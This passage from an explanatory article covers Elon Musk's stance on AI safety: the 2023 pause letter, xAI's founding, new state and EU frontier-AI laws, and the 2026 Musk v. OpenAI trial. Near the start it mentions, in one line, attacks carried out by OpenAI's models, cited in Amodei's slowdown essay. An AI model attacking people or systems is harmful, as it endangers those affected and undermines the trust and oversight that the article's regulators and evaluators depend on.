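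Musk could also have started with a smaller step, joining the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already use it to share information about threats, although they don't show each other unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that xAI is not a member.

In September Musk's position seemed to shift again. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve AI more slowly, and cited the attacks by OpenAI's models. He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Musk's scheme might need a waiver too, since rivals who jointly delay a product risk an antitrust case. Altman said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators.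 Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). That didn't commit xAI to anything, although outside evaluators are much closer to the "independent parties" of 2023 than to rivals checking each other's work.

President Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown that weekend. He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

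### The laws that passed

American states and the European Union have written their own rules. The main duties and powers below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

| Law | Main duties or powers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
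| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers available since August 2026 |

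The state laws mostly do the job Musk gave his committee, which was to find out what developers are doing. They make disclosure compulsory, a requirement he never mentioned, and they skip his waiting period, since companies must disclose now whether or not anyone has agreed on further rules. The European Commission has oversight in his sense as well as insight, because it can keep a model off the market without waiting for a rival to complain. The audits in Illinois come closest to his "independent parties". Unlike rival developers, auditors gain nothing by delaying a model, but if developers choose and pay them, they may be as reluctant as FINRA to find fault.

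## OpenAI, the pause letter and Musk's own AI company

Musk also told Barker that the AI industry needed another competitor, "a significant third horse in the race", according to Axios. He praised OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and said that X.AI, Twitter and Tesla might have something similar, but he didn't want to "jump the gun" on announcements. Reporters mentioned the pause letter as background but didn't quote anything he said about it in London.

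Musk had raised the idea of a third horse five weeks earlier. On 17 April, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would create a "third option" to compete with Microsoft and Google, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Wants to Build Own ChatGPT AI to Rival Microsoft and Google* (2023). In London he added that Twitter and Tesla might play a role. Axios reports that he thought a competitor needed talented people, data and a lot of expensive computing power. Twitter had years of public posts, and Musk had told CNBC on 16 May that Tesla had the computing power to build a language model as good as ChatGPT.

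### Musk's quarrel with OpenAI

A week before he praised the partnership in London, Musk worried on CNBC that Microsoft might control OpenAI more than OpenAI's leaders realised. Microsoft's investment gave it rights to OpenAI's software and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so he thought it could cut OpenAI off at any time. The two remarks are compatible, because a partnership can work well as a business and still give one partner too much power. Musk would have had great influence over all three companies in the version of the partnership he had in mind.

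He also gave CNBC his account of why OpenAI exists. He and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had been close friends and used to argue about AI late into the evening. Musk thought Page was careless about its dangers, and he estimated that Google had three quarters of the world's AI talent at the time. The "final straw" came when Page called him a "specist" for favouring human consciousness over machine consciousness. Musk therefore wanted an organisation that was the opposite of Google, a nonprofit that would publish its code. He said he chose OpenAI's name, recruited its key scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and was "the reason OpenAI exists".

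The most quoted line from that interview is "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here". In CNBC's transcript, Musk says this when asked whether he should have asked for some control in return for his money. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Pastis, 2023) instead presents it as regret about leaving OpenAI before it took off.

Musk compared OpenAI to a charity that raises money to save the Amazon rainforest, then becomes a lumber company and cuts the forest down. The comparison shows why a donor would be angry, but it holds only if making a profit defeats OpenAI's purpose in the way that logging defeats conservation. OpenAI's founders didn't think so at the time. By 2017 they were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit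 against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control of the organisation, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to join a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". It called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

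The letter argued that developers were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even they, could understand, predict or reliably control. It called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, that would ensure systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also asked for new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. These measures went much further than the insight committee Musk proposed in London two months later.

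Staff at the Future of Life Institute, not Musk, wrote the pause letter, in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Most signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Musk said his friend Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, had asked him to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565.

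Many people who worried about AI still opposed the pause. Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that Geoffrey Hinton thought it made no sense because the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning that each company might prefer that everyone stop but none wants to stop alone. The institute agreed with much of this. It believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another. It thought a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure, but it had no way to make them commit.

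### Did Musk want time to catch up?

Bloomberg, citing state filings, also reported that Musk registered X.AI in March, the month he signed the letter. If the day was 9 March, he registered it 13 days before the date on the letter. He was therefore asking other companies to pause while he prepared to compete with them.

The pause would have suited Musk. It applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a company without a model could still have hired staff, bought chips and trained its first model during it. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 but could not have trained a stronger successor.

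But the advantage would probably have been small. The institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and it was likely too short for a company that had barely started. A six-month pause from 22 March would have ended in late September. Musk launched the company publicly, as xAI, on 12 July, and Pastis found little on its website beyond a list of people and a goal. A longer pause would have helped him more, and the letter asked for "at least" six months.

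Musk voiced fears about AI long before he founded xAI. In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2017 he told American state governors that it was a "fundamental risk" to civilisation. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the concern to help a company he registered in 2023, though he may also have seen a commercial benefit.

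Musk told CNBC in May that he had known the pause letter would be "futile" and signed it to put his view on record. On 16 June, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he said again that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree". If he never expected a pause, he can't have been relying on the letter to hold OpenAI back, and his signature is weaker evidence that he was trying to stop anyone, for safety or for profit. But he said this only after the letter had failed, when he had nothing to lose by saying so.

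None of this affects the letter's argument, which depends on whether developers could control their systems. The suspicion about X.AI does not apply to Bengio and Russell, who helped write the letter.

### The 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He accused them of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose for something else. He also sued Microsoft for helping them by investing $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023.

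Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. He also sought up to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, or up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. That weakens the accusation that he sued for money, but breaking up OpenAI's business would still have helped xAI.

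Musk began testifying in Oakland, California, on 28 April. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the jury AI "could kill us all", and offered *Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. He also retold the story about Page. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to prevent such a disaster was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it.

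Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers soon lost patience. "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," she said, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. She also barred Russell, a witness, from discussing catastrophe or extinction. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo insisted that the risk was real, she answered that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. Her ruling made sense because the jury could decide whether OpenAI had misused donations without knowing how likely AI was to kill everyone. The company's promises about safety were still arguably relevant, because Molo said it had abandoned them.

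OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions and had supported a for-profit arm when he thought he could run it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. OpenAI also argued that Musk had tried to hire its staff for a rival business. Under the rule of "unclean hands", a court can refuse to help someone who has behaved wrongly in the same matter.

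On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide any of this. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once.

The decisive question was whether Musk had known about the conduct he was suing over more than three years before he sued. He first went to court in February 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August, so the cutoff fell in 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019, as Schrager reported in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Molo emphasized 2023, when Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. But Musk's rainforest complaint on CNBC was about a nonprofit turning into a business, which pointed back to 2019.

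Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never considered the unclean-hands defence. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the ground for the verdict a "calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, but he then wrote that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the court had not decided.

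Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor, because appeals courts usually defer to a trial court's findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge considered the time limit a factual issue and thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. News organisations do not appear to have reported a ruling on any appeal by early December 2026.

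### How much Musk gave OpenAI

The trial also helps settle how much Musk donated. Some reports in 2023 put the figure at $100 million. Musk said on CNBC that May that he wasn't sure of the exact number but that it was "on the order of $50 million". A motion he filed in 2024 put the figure at $44 million for 2016 to 2020. He said in court in 2026, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

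The best figure for Musk's cash donations is $38 million, because he stated that figure under oath, when a larger one would have helped him more. The $44 million figure may include indirect support, since it covers years after his direct donations ended. His phrase "in strict monetary terms" suggests that he also values his non-financial help, such as recruiting Sutskever. That help may have been very valuable, but it was not a $100 million donation. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about $3,500 for every dollar of the $38 million.

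### Is it better to have Musk in the race?

On the day he launched xAI, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but this didn't seem "realistic". So he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. The argument is that other companies will build powerful AI whatever he does, so it is better for at least one builder to care about safety.

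This argument is reasonable if xAI is safer than its competitors and doesn't make them more reckless. The second condition is doubtful. A third major competitor makes control of AI less concentrated, and concentration was Musk's worry about Google, but the pause letter he signed blamed the danger on a race. Every new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry and is one more company that has to agree before a pause can work.

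Musk had already helped start OpenAI as a careful alternative to Google, and by his own account it turned into a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. Anyone who accepts that account has reason to doubt that good intentions at the start will keep xAI safe. xAI is also a for-profit company, so it does not meet the standard Musk set in court, that AI should be kept away from people trying to make money from it.

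The evidence about xAI's safety work is mixed. Its first adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about catastrophic risks from AI. But Musk chose to rely on the AI's curiosity instead of programming morality into it, because he feared that someone could invert that morality. This approach makes people's safety depend on the AI's curiosity, and a curious AI might still treat them badly.

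The OpenAI trial raised doubts about how closely Musk follows AI safety. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, and that OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". Both points weaken the claim that his personal concern makes xAI safer, but neither shows that xAI's models are dangerous, since a chief executive can leave such documents to specialists.

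OpenAI's lawyer also asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to build its chatbot, Grok. Musk called this a general practice in the industry and, when pressed, answered "Partly". If xAI copies some of Grok's abilities from the company it is meant to improve on, it has to show that it adds better safeguards.

There is also evidence in Musk's favour, including his support for California's SB 1047. His rocket company, SpaceX, has sold computing power to Anthropic, which competes with xAI. The sale is hard to explain if his only aim is to slow his rivals down, but it is equally hard to explain if he wants to slow a dangerous race, unless he thinks Anthropic is unusually safe.

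Musk at first defended xAI only as a response to something he couldn't prevent, but by 2026 he also wanted the abundance he expected AI to bring. His remark that year against pressing a stop button doesn't contradict his earlier wish for a pause, because a permanent stop is more drastic.
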